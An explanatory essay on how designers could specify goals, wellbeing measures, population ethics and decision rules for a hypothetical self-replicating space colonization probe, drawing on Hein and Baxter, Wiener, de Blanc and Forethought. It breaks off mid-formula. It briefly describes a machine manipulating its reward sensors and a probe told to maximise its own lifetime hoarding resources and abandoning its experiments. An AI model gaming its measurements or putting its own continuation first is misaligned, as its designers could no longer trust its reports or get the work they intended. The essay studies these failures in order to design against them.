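# Specifying the "best decision" for an autonomous space colonization system: why goals and values are hard to define in advance

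## The system, the distances, and what must be settled before launch

A colonization system is an autonomous machine, together with all the machines it goes on to build, that people send to settle other star systems with no human supervisor on site. Nobody has built one, but engineers and physicists have proposed related systems for decades. Most are self-replicating probes that would travel to a star, mine its asteroids or moons, and build more probes from the material. The physicist Frank Tipler favoured this design largely because of its cost. Hein and Baxter explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) that the civilisation pays only for the first probe, and that probe's descendants explore the Galaxy at no further charge. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives reasons for settling other star systems. A species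 that means to outlive its star must eventually move, and anyone who counts every human life as a good has a reason to want more of them in more places. He adds that such a probe needs a very capable AI, and that its makers must somehow constrain what that AI can do.

The machine would act for decades or centuries on instructions that its designers wrote before it left. Those instructions must cover what the machine is for and how it chooses among possible actions. The specification is everything the designers fix in advance on these two matters. An instruction to make the best decision in every situation would be incomplete, because a decision is best only by some measure, which someone has to supply before launch.

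The colonization systems in this literature exist only as designs. Evidence about how much people will entrust to a distant machine comes from spacecraft that have flown, which are far simpler.

### Four kinds of probe

Andreas Hein, a space systems engineer, and Stephen Baxter, a science-fiction novelist, sort AI probes into four classes according to what people would send them to do.

An Explorer carries out a science programme that its designers wrote before departure, in a star system they have already studied by telescope. It can also make spare parts from stored designs. Hein and Baxter's example is Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's 1970s study, which Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) describes as a flyby of Barnard's Star with no intervention from Earth. A Philosopher writes its own programme on arrival. It notices something unexpected,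 forms and tests hypotheses, and may build sub-probes or copies of itself. A Founder uses local resources on a large scale to prepare a habitat for people, and perhaps alters the conditions of a whole planet (terraforming). In some versions it also grows the first inhabitants from frozen embryos or stored genetic data and raises them. An Ambassador handles first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence on humanity's behalf.

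A colonization system is a Founder that also sends out more Founders. Of the four classes, it has the most severe specification problem, for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent the machine must be.

An Explorer's designers can define success as a list of measurements, but a Founder's designers have no such list. In Hein and Baxter's mission plan, the probe's AI decides whether to build colonies in open space or on a surface, and that choice shapes how people will live there for as long as the colony lasts. A Founder's mistakes are also more serious. Hein and Baxter expect little tolerance for failure in terraforming, and they describe a planet as an enormously complex system with limited predictability.

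Raising the children is the hardest part. A probe that brings up a first generation without adult humans will pass on some set of values, whether or not anybody chose them. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint infants with, say, religious or libertarian values, and they point out that parents and teachers in ordinary societies do something similar. Giving the children less guidance is also a choice, because it leaves more of their values to the accident of how the colony began. Hein and Baxter illustrate this with James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982), in which robots hand out goods freely to a colony's first children, and generations later nobody there has thought of restricting the supply of anything. They also propose tests within the solar system for the Founder's skills in mining, design and construction, but none for its ability to raise a child.

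A Founder faces its hard decisions on every mission that goes well, even if it never rewrites its own goals. An Ambassador faces its hard decisions only if it meets someone, which Hein and Baxter class as a low-probability event. The Ambassador is arguably still the worse case, since it speaks for everybody and might reveal Earth's position to something hostile, but they suggest that people could debate and agree on a protocol for it before launch. The Philosopher raises a different worry. One version could rewrite its own goals, and Hein and Baxter leave open how anyone could be sure that it would then do no harm. A Founder with the same design would raise the same worry.

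### The example mission

In a simplified example, a probe leaves the solar system at a tenth of the speed of light for a star 10 light-years away. It has orders to establish a thriving settlement and then send out more probes. No existing craft comes close to that speed. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, moves at about 61,000 kilometres an hour and would have to go nearly 1,800 times faster.

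The voyage takes 100 years. News of the arrival reaches Earth in year 110, and the earliest reply reaches the probe in year 120. After any later event at the target, the machine also waits at least 20 years for an answer. Suppose that in year 130 it finds native microbes on the planet it has begun to prepare for settlers. Earth learns of them in year 140, and the machine receives an answer in year 150 at the earliest. In the meantime, it has to either continue preparing the planet or stop.

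The people who write the system's instructions will be dead before it uses the most important ones. In the generic probe that Hein and Baxter sketch, the main AI computer stays off between the stars, where its solar panels can't power it, so it would begin its main reasoning only on arrival. Its instructions would by then be a century old unless Earth had sent new ones by radio, and getting such corrections to the probe is a separate problem.

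### What spacecraft decide for themselves today

Current missions delegate much less to their machines. A probe enters a "safe" mode when its navigation fails, and a Mars rover stops or backs away when it meets an unexpected obstacle. Both wait for orders from mission control when a situation is truly new.

An early step beyond this was Remote Agent, an AI program that NASA allowed to run its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) describes its planning component as the first automatic planner to operate in interplanetary space. Controllers could give the program goals instead of step-by-step commands. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* gives the example of photographing a given list of asteroids during the next week and thrusting for 90% of the time. The program ran for 29 hours and later for another six, and met all the experiment's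 objectives. It also hit a bug that had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission. The team dealt with the bug by asking Remote Agent for a new plan. Controllers could reach the probe by radio within minutes, and anyone could check whether it had met its goal.

Rovers now use feature recognition to choose interesting rocks to examine, but people on Earth decide beforehand which features count as interesting. Automation has gone further in route planning. NASA reports that its Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI model, had planned on Earth from orbital images and slope data. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked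 more than 500,000 variables. They also made small changes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the human drivers divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor because ground-level photographs, which the model had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples there.

Voyager 1 marks the present limit of correcting a spacecraft from the ground. According to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026), the mission team learned on 14 November 2026 that the spacecraft had stopped sending data. Five days later, according to ABC News' *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away* (2026), controllers received a signal that had taken exactly 24 hours to arrive. The signal was strong but carried no data. In *Light-day journey*, Foust (2026) quotes project manager Suzanne Dodd as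 saying that diagnosing anything takes two days and that she was confident the data would return. Engineers had eventually corrected a similar fault that appeared in 2023.

| Spacecraft and distance | Signal time, one way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 under Remote Agent, 96 million km | about 5 minutes | about 11 minutes |
| Mars at its average distance, 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
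| Mars at the time of the AI-planned drives, 362 million km | about 20 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| Voyager 1 in November 2026, 26 billion km | 24 hours | 2 days |
| The example mission at its target, 10 light-years | 10 years | 20 years |

The last delay is more than 3,600 times Voyager's, but length is not the only difference. Voyager 1 can operate with a two-day exchange because it has very little to decide. Safe mode also works for a probe because stopping to wait usually loses little but time, whereas a settlement with people in it cannot stop for 20 years.

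### The parts of a specification

For the example mission, then, the designers must settle before launch what controllers now settle as they go. That comes to five things: a description of the world, a goal function, a decision rule, a horizon, and a rule for accepting changes. Hein and Baxter use a formula, which they take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that shows how most of these fit together:

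$$V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T} = E\left[\sum_{i=s}^{t} r_g(I_{g,s,i})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the machine, treated as a function that takes everything it has done and observed so far and returns its next action. The environment is $\mu$, the goal is $g$, and $T$ is the period the sum covers, from step $s$ to step $t$. $I$ is the record of actions and observations up to a given step, and $r_g$ scores that record between 0 and 1 according to how well it meets the goal. $E$ is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The expression gives the amount of goal achievement to expect from this machine in this environment over this period.

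The description of the world is the machine's stand-in for $\mu$. It contains what the machine believes about its surroundings and the effects of its actions. For the example mission, it includes the orbits and masses of the target's planets, which astronomers measured from 10 light-years away more than a century before the machine needs them, and a model of how a sealed habitat behaves when its crops fail. It also has to specify what the words in the orders refer to, such as what counts as a settlement or a person. Much of it will be wrong. Hein and Baxter argue that the performance of a simple Explorer trained in advance on solar-system data falls towards zero as its surroundings stop resembling the solar system. The designers therefore also have to give a Founder a way to revise its description as it learns.

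A goal function, also called a utility function, is a rule that gives each possible outcome or history a number, with higher meaning better. "A thriving settlement, then more probes" is not yet a goal function. That instruction doesn't rank a future in which 10,000 people live well at the target and no probe ever leaves against one in which 500 people get by and 40 probes depart. The machine needs a ranking because its early choices about metal and energy will favour one future or the other. It also matters whether the function scores outcomes or whole histories. If it scores only the state of things in year 300, it gives the same number to two settlements that look identical then, even if one of them wiped out the native microbes on the way.

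The decision rule is the procedure that turns the goal function and the machine's beliefs into a choice of action. Two machines with the same goals and beliefs can choose differently if their decision rules differ. Suppose each can either build a modest habitat in orbit, which it values at 0.5 and expects to succeed with a probability of 99%, or settle the planet's surface, which it values at 0.9 and expects to succeed with a probability of only 60%. Failure on the surface would kill everyone and has a value of 0. A machine that maximises expected value chooses the surface, because 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 is greater than 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. A machine that rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of killing everyone chooses the orbital habitat.

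The horizon, $T$, is how far into the future the system counts consequences. It can determine whether the system expands beyond its first settlement. Suppose the goal function counts successful settlements and the horizon ends 100 years after arrival. If the next star is also 10 light-years away, a daughter probe that leaves 50 years after arrival and travels for 100 years will reach it 50 years after the horizon ends. The second settlement then scores nothing, so spending material on it does not raise the system's score. With a horizon of 10,000 years, the system may instead sacrifice the comfort of the first few generations to start sooner on the next hundred stars.

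The rule for accepting changes specifies who may alter the other four parts, how the machine recognises those people, and what it does while it waits to hear from them. The formula has no symbol for this rule. It treats a message from Earth as one more observation, like a thermometer reading, and the message has no authority unless the designers arrange for that separately. In year 150 of the example mission, the machine receives an order to leave alone the planet that has microbes. The agency that launched the probe may no longer exist, and the order may come from a successor that the designers never heard of. There may also be adults who grew up at the target, want the planet, and would live with the consequences of the order, while everyone on Earth is 10 light-years away. The designers have to decide about 150 years ahead whose instructions the machine should follow.

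### Wiener's warning

Long before anyone could have built such a machine, Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) warned that people who start a machine and cannot effectively interfere with it afterwards had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. Stopping a machine takes information as well as power, and when it works through its data faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the makers to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

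Wiener was thinking of machines that act too fast for people to intervene. Even a slow machine can finish before people can intervene if it is far enough away. The builders on the example mission could work at the pace of an ordinary construction site and still finish a city before the first objection to its foundations arrived. The factory owner's news came six months late, while an exchange with the example mission takes 20 years, 40 times as long.

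A more capable machine would not remove the difficulty either, because a machine can be good at reaching a goal that was not worth reaching. Wiener's example was a machine that learns strategy from a war game whose rules differ from what its country wants. Such a machine may win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of the country's survival.

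## Writing the goal down

The probe in the example mission is ordered to establish a thriving settlement and then send out more probes. To turn this order into a goal function, the designers have to tie each word to something the machine can recognise, and then specify which settlements are better than others. Nobody has done this for a real probe. The relevant work is theoretical and includes formal definitions of goals, a sketch of a mission to Tau Ceti, a small computation about a corridor, and a good deal of moral philosophy.

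### What the formula leaves blank

The formula for expected goal achievement grew out of attempts to measure intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scored a machine by the total reward it could expect over its lifetime, with one reward entering the record after each action and observation. Ben Goertzel extended this by adding explicit goals, each with its own scoring function $r_g$, and then added up the results over many goals and environments:

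$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

$V$ is the expected achievement of one goal in one environment, $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of that environment, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of that goal in that environment. Hein and Baxter give the example of two machines that both score 0.4, one with an expected achievement of 0.2 on each of two goals and the other with 0.4 on a single goal.

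The measure compares how well machines achieve goals that have already been chosen. A machine that excels at covering the target planet with solar panels scores as well as one that excels at raising children, if the two goals carry equal weight. Someone has to write $r_g$ separately. For the Founder, Hein and Baxter assume that $r_g$ is close to 1 only if the machine meets several strict safety conditions. A settlement could meet all of these conditions and still be a miserable place to live.

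The function $r_g$ also leaves out the settlers themselves. It scores a record of actions and observations, and the observations are only camera images and sensor readings. If the sensors report clean air, the score is the same whether the air is clean or the sensors have jammed. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) rejects goals of this kind. He argues that designers care about changes in the outside world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy, which the machine may find ways to manipulate. He would rather define the goal over the world itself. In practice, that means defining it over the machine's model of the world, which creates another problem when the model changes.

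### Goals for a probe to Tau Ceti

Özkural (2018) makes a more concrete attempt in *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions*. His fusion-powered probe would take about 132 years to reach Tau Ceti, 11.9 light-years away, so its designers would face much the same delays as the example mission's designers.

He describes two ways to give the machine a goal. The designers can write a logical statement for it to make true, such as that its distance from Tau Ceti is less than 1 astronomical unit (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Or they can give it a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as minimising the distance to the star minus 1 AU, without running out of fuel. In plain English, the order is to travel to Tau Ceti and stop in an orbit about 1 AU from the star.

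As printed, neither formula matches the English. The first allows distances of less than 1 AU, so it would permit the probe to fly into Tau Ceti. The second minimizes the distance minus 1 AU, which is lowest at the star's centre, so it would require the probe to fly there. The formulas are only a sketch, and any programmer would catch the error in the first simulation and add an absolute value sign. A mistake in the definition of "thriving" would be much harder to catch, because it wouldn't cause an obvious failure in simulation, such as a collision.

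Özkural also discusses how exact a goal should be. An order to orbit at 1.0 AU, give or take 10 metres, could make the mission give up a great deal for the sake of precision. A "universal goal", such as gathering as much information as possible, leaves a capable machine free to plan. But he warns against open-ended goals, because a probe told to maximise its own lifetime would probably save its resources and eventually stop doing experiments. He proposes combining a fairly general goal with limits on place, time and energy, and ranking the goals by importance. If reaching the system matters more than achieving a stable orbit, a probe with a damaged engine can switch to a flyby.

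His most detailed goal is to maximise the true information that the probe discovers about the target system and sends to Earth. Simple questions count for more than complicated ones, so learning whether the system has rocky planets matters more than learning how many mountains on one of them exceed 12,000 metres. The probe must also preserve its resources and critical systems, stay within set bounds of space, time and energy, and avoid interfering with any intelligent agents it meets.

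Little of this applies to a settlement. A survey probe can check what it has learned by seeing whether its predictions improve, but there is no comparable check on whether people are thriving. The rule against interference is sensible for a survey, but it would forbid a Founder's main task, raising children, which requires constant interference with intelligent agents.

### A first draft

Suppose the designers begin with something simple:

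$$U = N\,w + k\,P$$

Here $N$ is the number of people living at the target in year 300, $w$ is their average wellbeing from 0 to 1, $P$ is the number of probes that have left, and $k$ is the value of one probe. This draft can compare the two futures that the bare order could not. If 10,000 people live well ($w = 0.8$) and no probe leaves, $U$ is 8,000. If 500 people live poorly ($w = 0.3$) and 40 probes leave, $U$ is 150 + 40$k$.

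The second future scores higher when $k$ is greater than about 196. So the designers have to decide whether one probe is worth more or less than 196 lives at full wellbeing, and the order doesn't help. Özkural, whose probe would also have several rewards to combine, suggests adding them in a weighted sum and testing the weights in simulation to see whether the machine behaves stably. Such a test could reveal that a $k$ of 10,000 leads the machine to strip its habitats for parts, but it would not settle whether 150 or 250 is the right value. Someone would still have to judge which of the simulated settlements is better.

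$N$ and $w$ raise harder problems than $k$ does. To compute $N$, the machine needs a test for what counts as a living human. On Earth today, almost any reasonable test gives nearly the same count, but a Founder might have good reasons to create cases where the tests disagree. Hein and Baxter discuss pantropy, a science-fiction idea in which engineers alter humans before conception to suit local conditions, which should take fewer resources than terraforming the planet. If the test requires a close match to today's human genome, heavily adapted settlers aren't counted, and the machine has no reason to keep them alive. If the test is descent from humans, it sets no limit on how much the machine may alter them. In James Blish's story "Surface Tension", which Hein and Baxter retell, the crew of a crashed ship create microscopic descendants who live in puddles. A machine that counted by descent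 could reach an $N$ of 10 million by creating people this small, in very little water.

A genome is also not quite enough to make a healthy person. The human body depends on microbes whose combined genes far outnumber its own, and Hein and Baxter point out that the probe would have to supply these microbes too. People might also disagree with the machine's count. In James Hogan's novel about children raised by robots, a later ship arrives from Earth with an ordinance proclaiming that the colonists have souls.

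### When the machine changes its model of the world

A machine that keeps learning may discover that a word in its goal refers to nothing. In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance, but once it has a complete scientific understanding of humans, it finds that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible. A Founder cannot avoid improving its model of the world, and doing so can conflict with keeping its goal fixed.

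De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a machine's model of what the world contains. His example is a machine that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a set temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it can no longer compute its goal, even though the region is as warm as before.

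De Blanc proposes translating the new model, $O_1$, back into the old one, $O_0$. He looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of the new model and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state of the old one. The machine then scores a new state by averaging the scores that the original goal function, $U$, gives the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The resulting goal function is $U \circ \phi$.

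To find the map, he treats each model as a finite list of hidden states. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He also introduces a map in the other direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

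$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1,$$

together with the same conditions in reverse. Under the first condition, the machine can start from a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. It should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The second condition requires both models to predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts the two maps to reduce the total mismatch, which de Blanc measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

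De Blanc tried this on a very small example. A machine believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points, found several solutions, and kept the best one. That solution matches the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square corresponds to each of the old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

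The corridor is a favourable case because the goal square has its own sensor reading. Suppose the machine had instead been told to stand on the second square from the left. The same map would give that square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of 0.503, making the middle square about half as good as the goal, though nobody decided that it should be. A colonization system might similarly learn to recognise a kind of being that its old model would have classed sometimes as a person and sometimes as a tool. This method could count it as half a person. That might be sensible, but the value would result from a similarity between predictions rather than a decision by the designers.

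The method also produces a translated goal when there may not be a good translation. Every state in the new model has to correspond to something in the old one, so the machine that finds no souls would still have a goal based on souls. A large remaining mismatch could serve as a warning, but de Blanc does not specify how large it must be before the machine should stop and ask for help.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for finite-state models, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the machine's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves open what to do when they change. A Founder would break that assumption almost as soon as it arrived, since its job is to build new instruments, vehicles and factories. He suggests that programmers could write the goal for one model and have it translated into many others before they switch the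 machine on. This would protect the goal only if the machine adopted a model that someone had anticipated before launch. De Blanc also recommends studying how people reinterpret their own values after such changes. People still wanted warm houses after physicists revised their account of heat, and explaining how they kept that goal could help.

### What a good life would be

Even with a reliable test for what counts as a person, the designers would need to define $w$. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes the three main philosophical accounts of wellbeing. The same probe would build something different under each account.

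According to hedonism, only good and bad conscious experiences matter, so the best use of the target's resources might be to support a huge number of simple minds in constant bliss, without friends, knowledge or anything to do. Objective list theories also include goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. On these theories, the blissful minds could be nearly worthless, and the probe should build towns with schools and concert halls. A hedonist could reply that the towns waste resources that might have supported more bliss.

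On the third account, preference satisfaction, people live well if they get what they want. This is awkward for a Founder because it brings up the people whose wants it must satisfy. It could increase its score by improving their lives or by bringing up a first generation that wants very little. Forethought warns that future people could do something similar by engineering their children's preferences so that the children are content in circumstances far worse than they might have had.

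These differences matter less on Earth. Money, health and education make most people better off on all three accounts, and friendship usually feels good as well as being valuable in itself. Forethought compares the accounts to mathematical curves that pass through the same few points and diverge widely beyond them. Successful theories of wellbeing agree about ordinary cases partly because philosophers built them to fit people's intuitions about those cases. If the designers tested their definitions of $w$ on ordinary human lives, all the definitions might pass. The definitions would conflict only once a machine could design new kinds of lives, and by then it would be light-years away.

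### How many people, and of what kind

The draft multiplies $N$ by $w$, which assumes the total view, on which a population is as good as the sum of its members' wellbeing. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, also includes other views. Critical-level views add each member's wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. Variable-value views combine the total with the average.

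Suppose the planet can support either 10,000 people with a wellbeing of 80 each or 100,000 people with a wellbeing of 10 each, where 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The last row below combines total and average wellbeing in one simple way, by multiplying the average by the square root of the population.

| View | 10,000 people at 80 | 100,000 people at 10 | Better settlement |
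|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | The larger |
| Critical level of 5 | 750,000 | 500,000 | The smaller |
| Critical level of 15 | 650,000 | −500,000 | The smaller |
| Average × square root of population | 8,000 | about 3,160 | The smaller |

With a critical level of 15, the larger settlement is worse than no settlement, although everyone in it has a life worth living. A machine following the total view would build it anyway. The designers can't wait for philosophers to find a theory that gets every case right. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Forethought's essay, mentions "impossibility theorems", which prove that certain seemingly obvious principles cannot all hold in any single theory of this kind. Whichever view the designers write down will therefore violate at least one of those principles.

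Digital minds complicate the count further. Özkural proposes running his probe with a virtual crew of simulated human brains, perhaps hundreds of them. If such minds are people, a probe ordered to settle 500 people could almost meet its target before leaving the solar system, then meet the rest by building computers on an asteroid, without farms or breathable air. If they are not people, those computers would not be a settlement.

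Forethought describes serious errors in giving digital beings either too few rights or too many. Digital beings that count morally might be kept as property, and might die in enormous numbers when people stopped running them. But if they had full voting rights, they could take control of society once they outnumbered biological humans, which could happen soon. People who think specifically human values matter would see that as a loss of almost everything worthwhile.

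Native life raises the question of whether the mission should go ahead at all. Forethought says that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused viewpoints, widespread settlement of other star systems could be a moral catastrophe, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve. Someone who thinks a planet full of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would consider this a terrible waste.

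When the example probe finds microbes in year 130, its goal function has to put them on the same scale as the settlers. If the microbes have a fixed finite weight in a sum like the draft, a large enough town will always outweigh them. If their weight is infinite, a single microbe can halt the settlement. Some moral views hold that such things cannot be compared. Forethought sets those views aside by assuming that, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good, which it calls a very substantive assumption. Any goal function that gives each outcome a single number makes the same assumption.

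### Multiplying instead of adding

The draft adds its terms, so a large gain in one can make up for a disaster in another. Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be closer to a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A society of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the ideal, as would a diverse society of happy drones engineered to serve.

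With ten factors, each at 0.9 of its best possible level, the average is 0.9 but the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. To keep half of the possible value, every factor must be at about 0.93. If nine factors stay at 0.9 and one falls to 0.1, the average only drops to 0.82, but the product drops to 0.04. In a similar example from Forethought, five factors are between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth is 0.03. The average of all six is 0.78 and the product is 0.021.

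The essay also considers the case where each factor independently takes a random value between 0 and 1. With $N$ factors, the expected value of the product is $2^{-N}$, or about 0.03 for five factors. Even a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives reaches only 0.034.

A single bad factor is especially worrying because designers may not know that it is bad. Forethought points out that most people since the beginning of agriculture have lived in societies with evils such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not find these obviously wrong. A goal function written in almost any past century would have included such a mistake, and a colonization system would have spread it through space along with whatever the designers got right.

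This toy model has a serious flaw. A product of positive factors can never fall below zero, and zero on this scale is extinction, so a colony whose people suffer constantly would score slightly better than no colony at all. Such a goal function would never justify shutting a project down because it was making things worse. The designers cannot fix this by letting every factor go negative, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number. Since −0.5 × −0.5 is 0.25, a settlement that was bad in two ways would score as a modest success. They could let only quality of life go below zero. A larger population would then make a miserable colony worse, which seems right, but the designers would have to decide exactly where zero lies. Forethought allows for futures worse than extinction elsewhere in the essay, but the multiplication model leaves them out.

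The assumption that the factors are independent is also weak, because a society that reasons well and bargains fairly might get many of them right together. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman adds that extreme fragility weakens the case for small improvements. If ten factors are each 0.5, their product is about 0.001, and perfecting one raises it only to about 0.002. He thinks far more value lies in futures where people tend to get things right systematically. For a probe's designers, this is a reason not to perfect one clause of the goal function while several others are still guesses. It favours letting the system learn more of the goal from people, though that has its own difficulties.

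### Fussy and easygoing views

How precise the designers need to be also depends on the moral view they start from. Forethought calls a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that humanity could achieve, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. The essay assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, meaning it is better than a 50-50 chance of the best feasible future or extinction.

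Forethought uses the term "easygoing liberalism" for a view many people might hold at first, that if people are rich, free and able to live as they like, the details don't need to be planned. It tests this view on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Forethought acknowledges a strong intuition in favour of guaranteeing this future over taking a 10% chance of the very best one and a 90% chance of extinction, but concludes that the intuition is mistaken.

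The argument depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, with no upper limit. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A settlement around a single star would be worth almost nothing by comparison. With a linear goal function, the second half of the example mission's order would far outweigh the first. The machine would treat the settlement mainly as a factory for probes, and the settlers' comfort would matter to the extent that it affected production.

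A bounded view sets a ceiling on value. This seems to suit a settlement better, since the machine could get near the ceiling and then have little reason to push further, but Forethought argues that most bounded views are fussy too. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a smooth value curve is almost straight over such a small range. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

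The order in which designers score and combine good and bad can change which settlement the machine builds. Suppose $x$ units of good have a value of $1 - e^{-x/2}$, which rises towards 1, and $x$ units of bad have the negative of that value. One settlement has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and none of bad. If the designers score the good and the bad separately and then add the results, the first settlement gets 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 and the second gets 0.92, so the machine builds the second. If they subtract the bad from the good first and apply the formula to the difference, the first gets 0.99 and the second still gets 0.92, so the machine builds the first.

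Forethought finds it more natural to score goods and bads separately, but this view is extremely demanding. In a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, devoting one part in 10²² to something bad can be enough to keep the future from being mostly great. Subtracting bads from goods before scoring gives an easygoing view, but Forethought finds that implausible too. It implies that if a future had a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, adding one pleasant solar system would make it mostly great.

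This is a strong argument against assuming that a good future is easy to reach, but it applies less directly to one probe. Forethought measures every future against the best that humanity could do with all the resources within reach, and it accepts that a future can fall far short of that and still be wonderful in absolute terms. The designers of the example mission could reasonably aim lower, for example by asking for 10,000 people living well and treating anything beyond that as a small bonus. Such a goal doesn't require a large population, but it still depends on who counts as a person and what counts as living well, and a machine could meet it with the wrong beings or the wrong kind of contentment.

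Designers who disagree about these views might try to average them. In Forethought's illustration, an unbounded view gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 and two bounded views give it 0.8 each, so the average is about 0.53. But the numbers from one view can't be compared directly with those from another, so the designers have to choose how to line up the scales. The essay compares a cautious plan, which has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70% chance of the best outcome, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the designers assume that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same under every view, the cautious plan wins easily. If they instead match the views in pairs, at points where the stakes seem to be the same under both, the ambitious plan comes out far ahead. Even if the designers agreed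 on every fact and on how much to trust each moral view, the machine they launched could still depend on how they lined up the scales.

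## Defining the best decision

Suppose the designers of the example mission have settled every argument about wellbeing, population and probes, and have a goal function that scores every possible history of the target system. The machine still can't look up the best decision, because it chooses actions, such as building a foundry or another probe, and many histories could follow from each one. To rank its actions it also needs probabilities, a horizon, a discount rate, an attitude to risk, and an account of what would happen if it acted differently. Most of the work on these inputs comes from decision theory and economics, and nobody has tested it on a probe.

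### Expected utility

The standard decision rule is to maximise expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \text{ if } a)\; U(h)$$

The machine takes the action $a^*$ whose possible histories $h$ have the highest average score $U(h)$, weighted by probability. This rule favoured the surface colony over the safer orbital habitat in the earlier example.

The main argument for this rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a chooser's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the chooser acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some function. One condition rules out circular preferences. A machine that preferred orbit A to B, B to C and C to A could burn all its fuel moving between them, because it would always prefer another orbit to the one it was in. The theorem doesn't specify the function, though, and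 it takes the probabilities in the gambles as given.

### Where the probabilities come from

A machine can revise its probabilities as evidence arrives, but it needs probabilities to start from. Suppose it must not begin terraforming if there is more than a 1% chance that the planet has native life. Its survey never gives a false positive but misses life one time in ten, and this time it detects none. If the designers set the starting probability at 1%, the chance of life is now about 0.1%, and the machine goes ahead. If they set it at 20%, the chance is still about 2.4%, and the machine stops. Astronomers know of only one planet where life began, so either starting figure would be hard to defend or refute.

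Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask which possible worlds a machine should consider and how much weight each should get. They discuss a 1964 proposal by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff to consider every environment that a computer could simulate and give more weight to simpler ones. His scheme assumes that the machine is outside the world it predicts, but a real probe is part of its world, and dust can wear away the processor that makes its predictions. Soares and Fallenstein list the version for a machine inside its own environment as an open problem.

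### Expand further, or stop and build?

The discount rate can matter more than any of the probabilities. Take a colonization system that spreads in all directions at a steady speed. It can keep turning what it finds into more probes, or stop at some time $T$ and use everything it has reached to build settlements. The volume within reach grows as the cube of time, so the resources at time $T$ are $kT^3$ for some constant $k$. If value loses weight at a yearly rate $r$, then stopping at $T$ is worth

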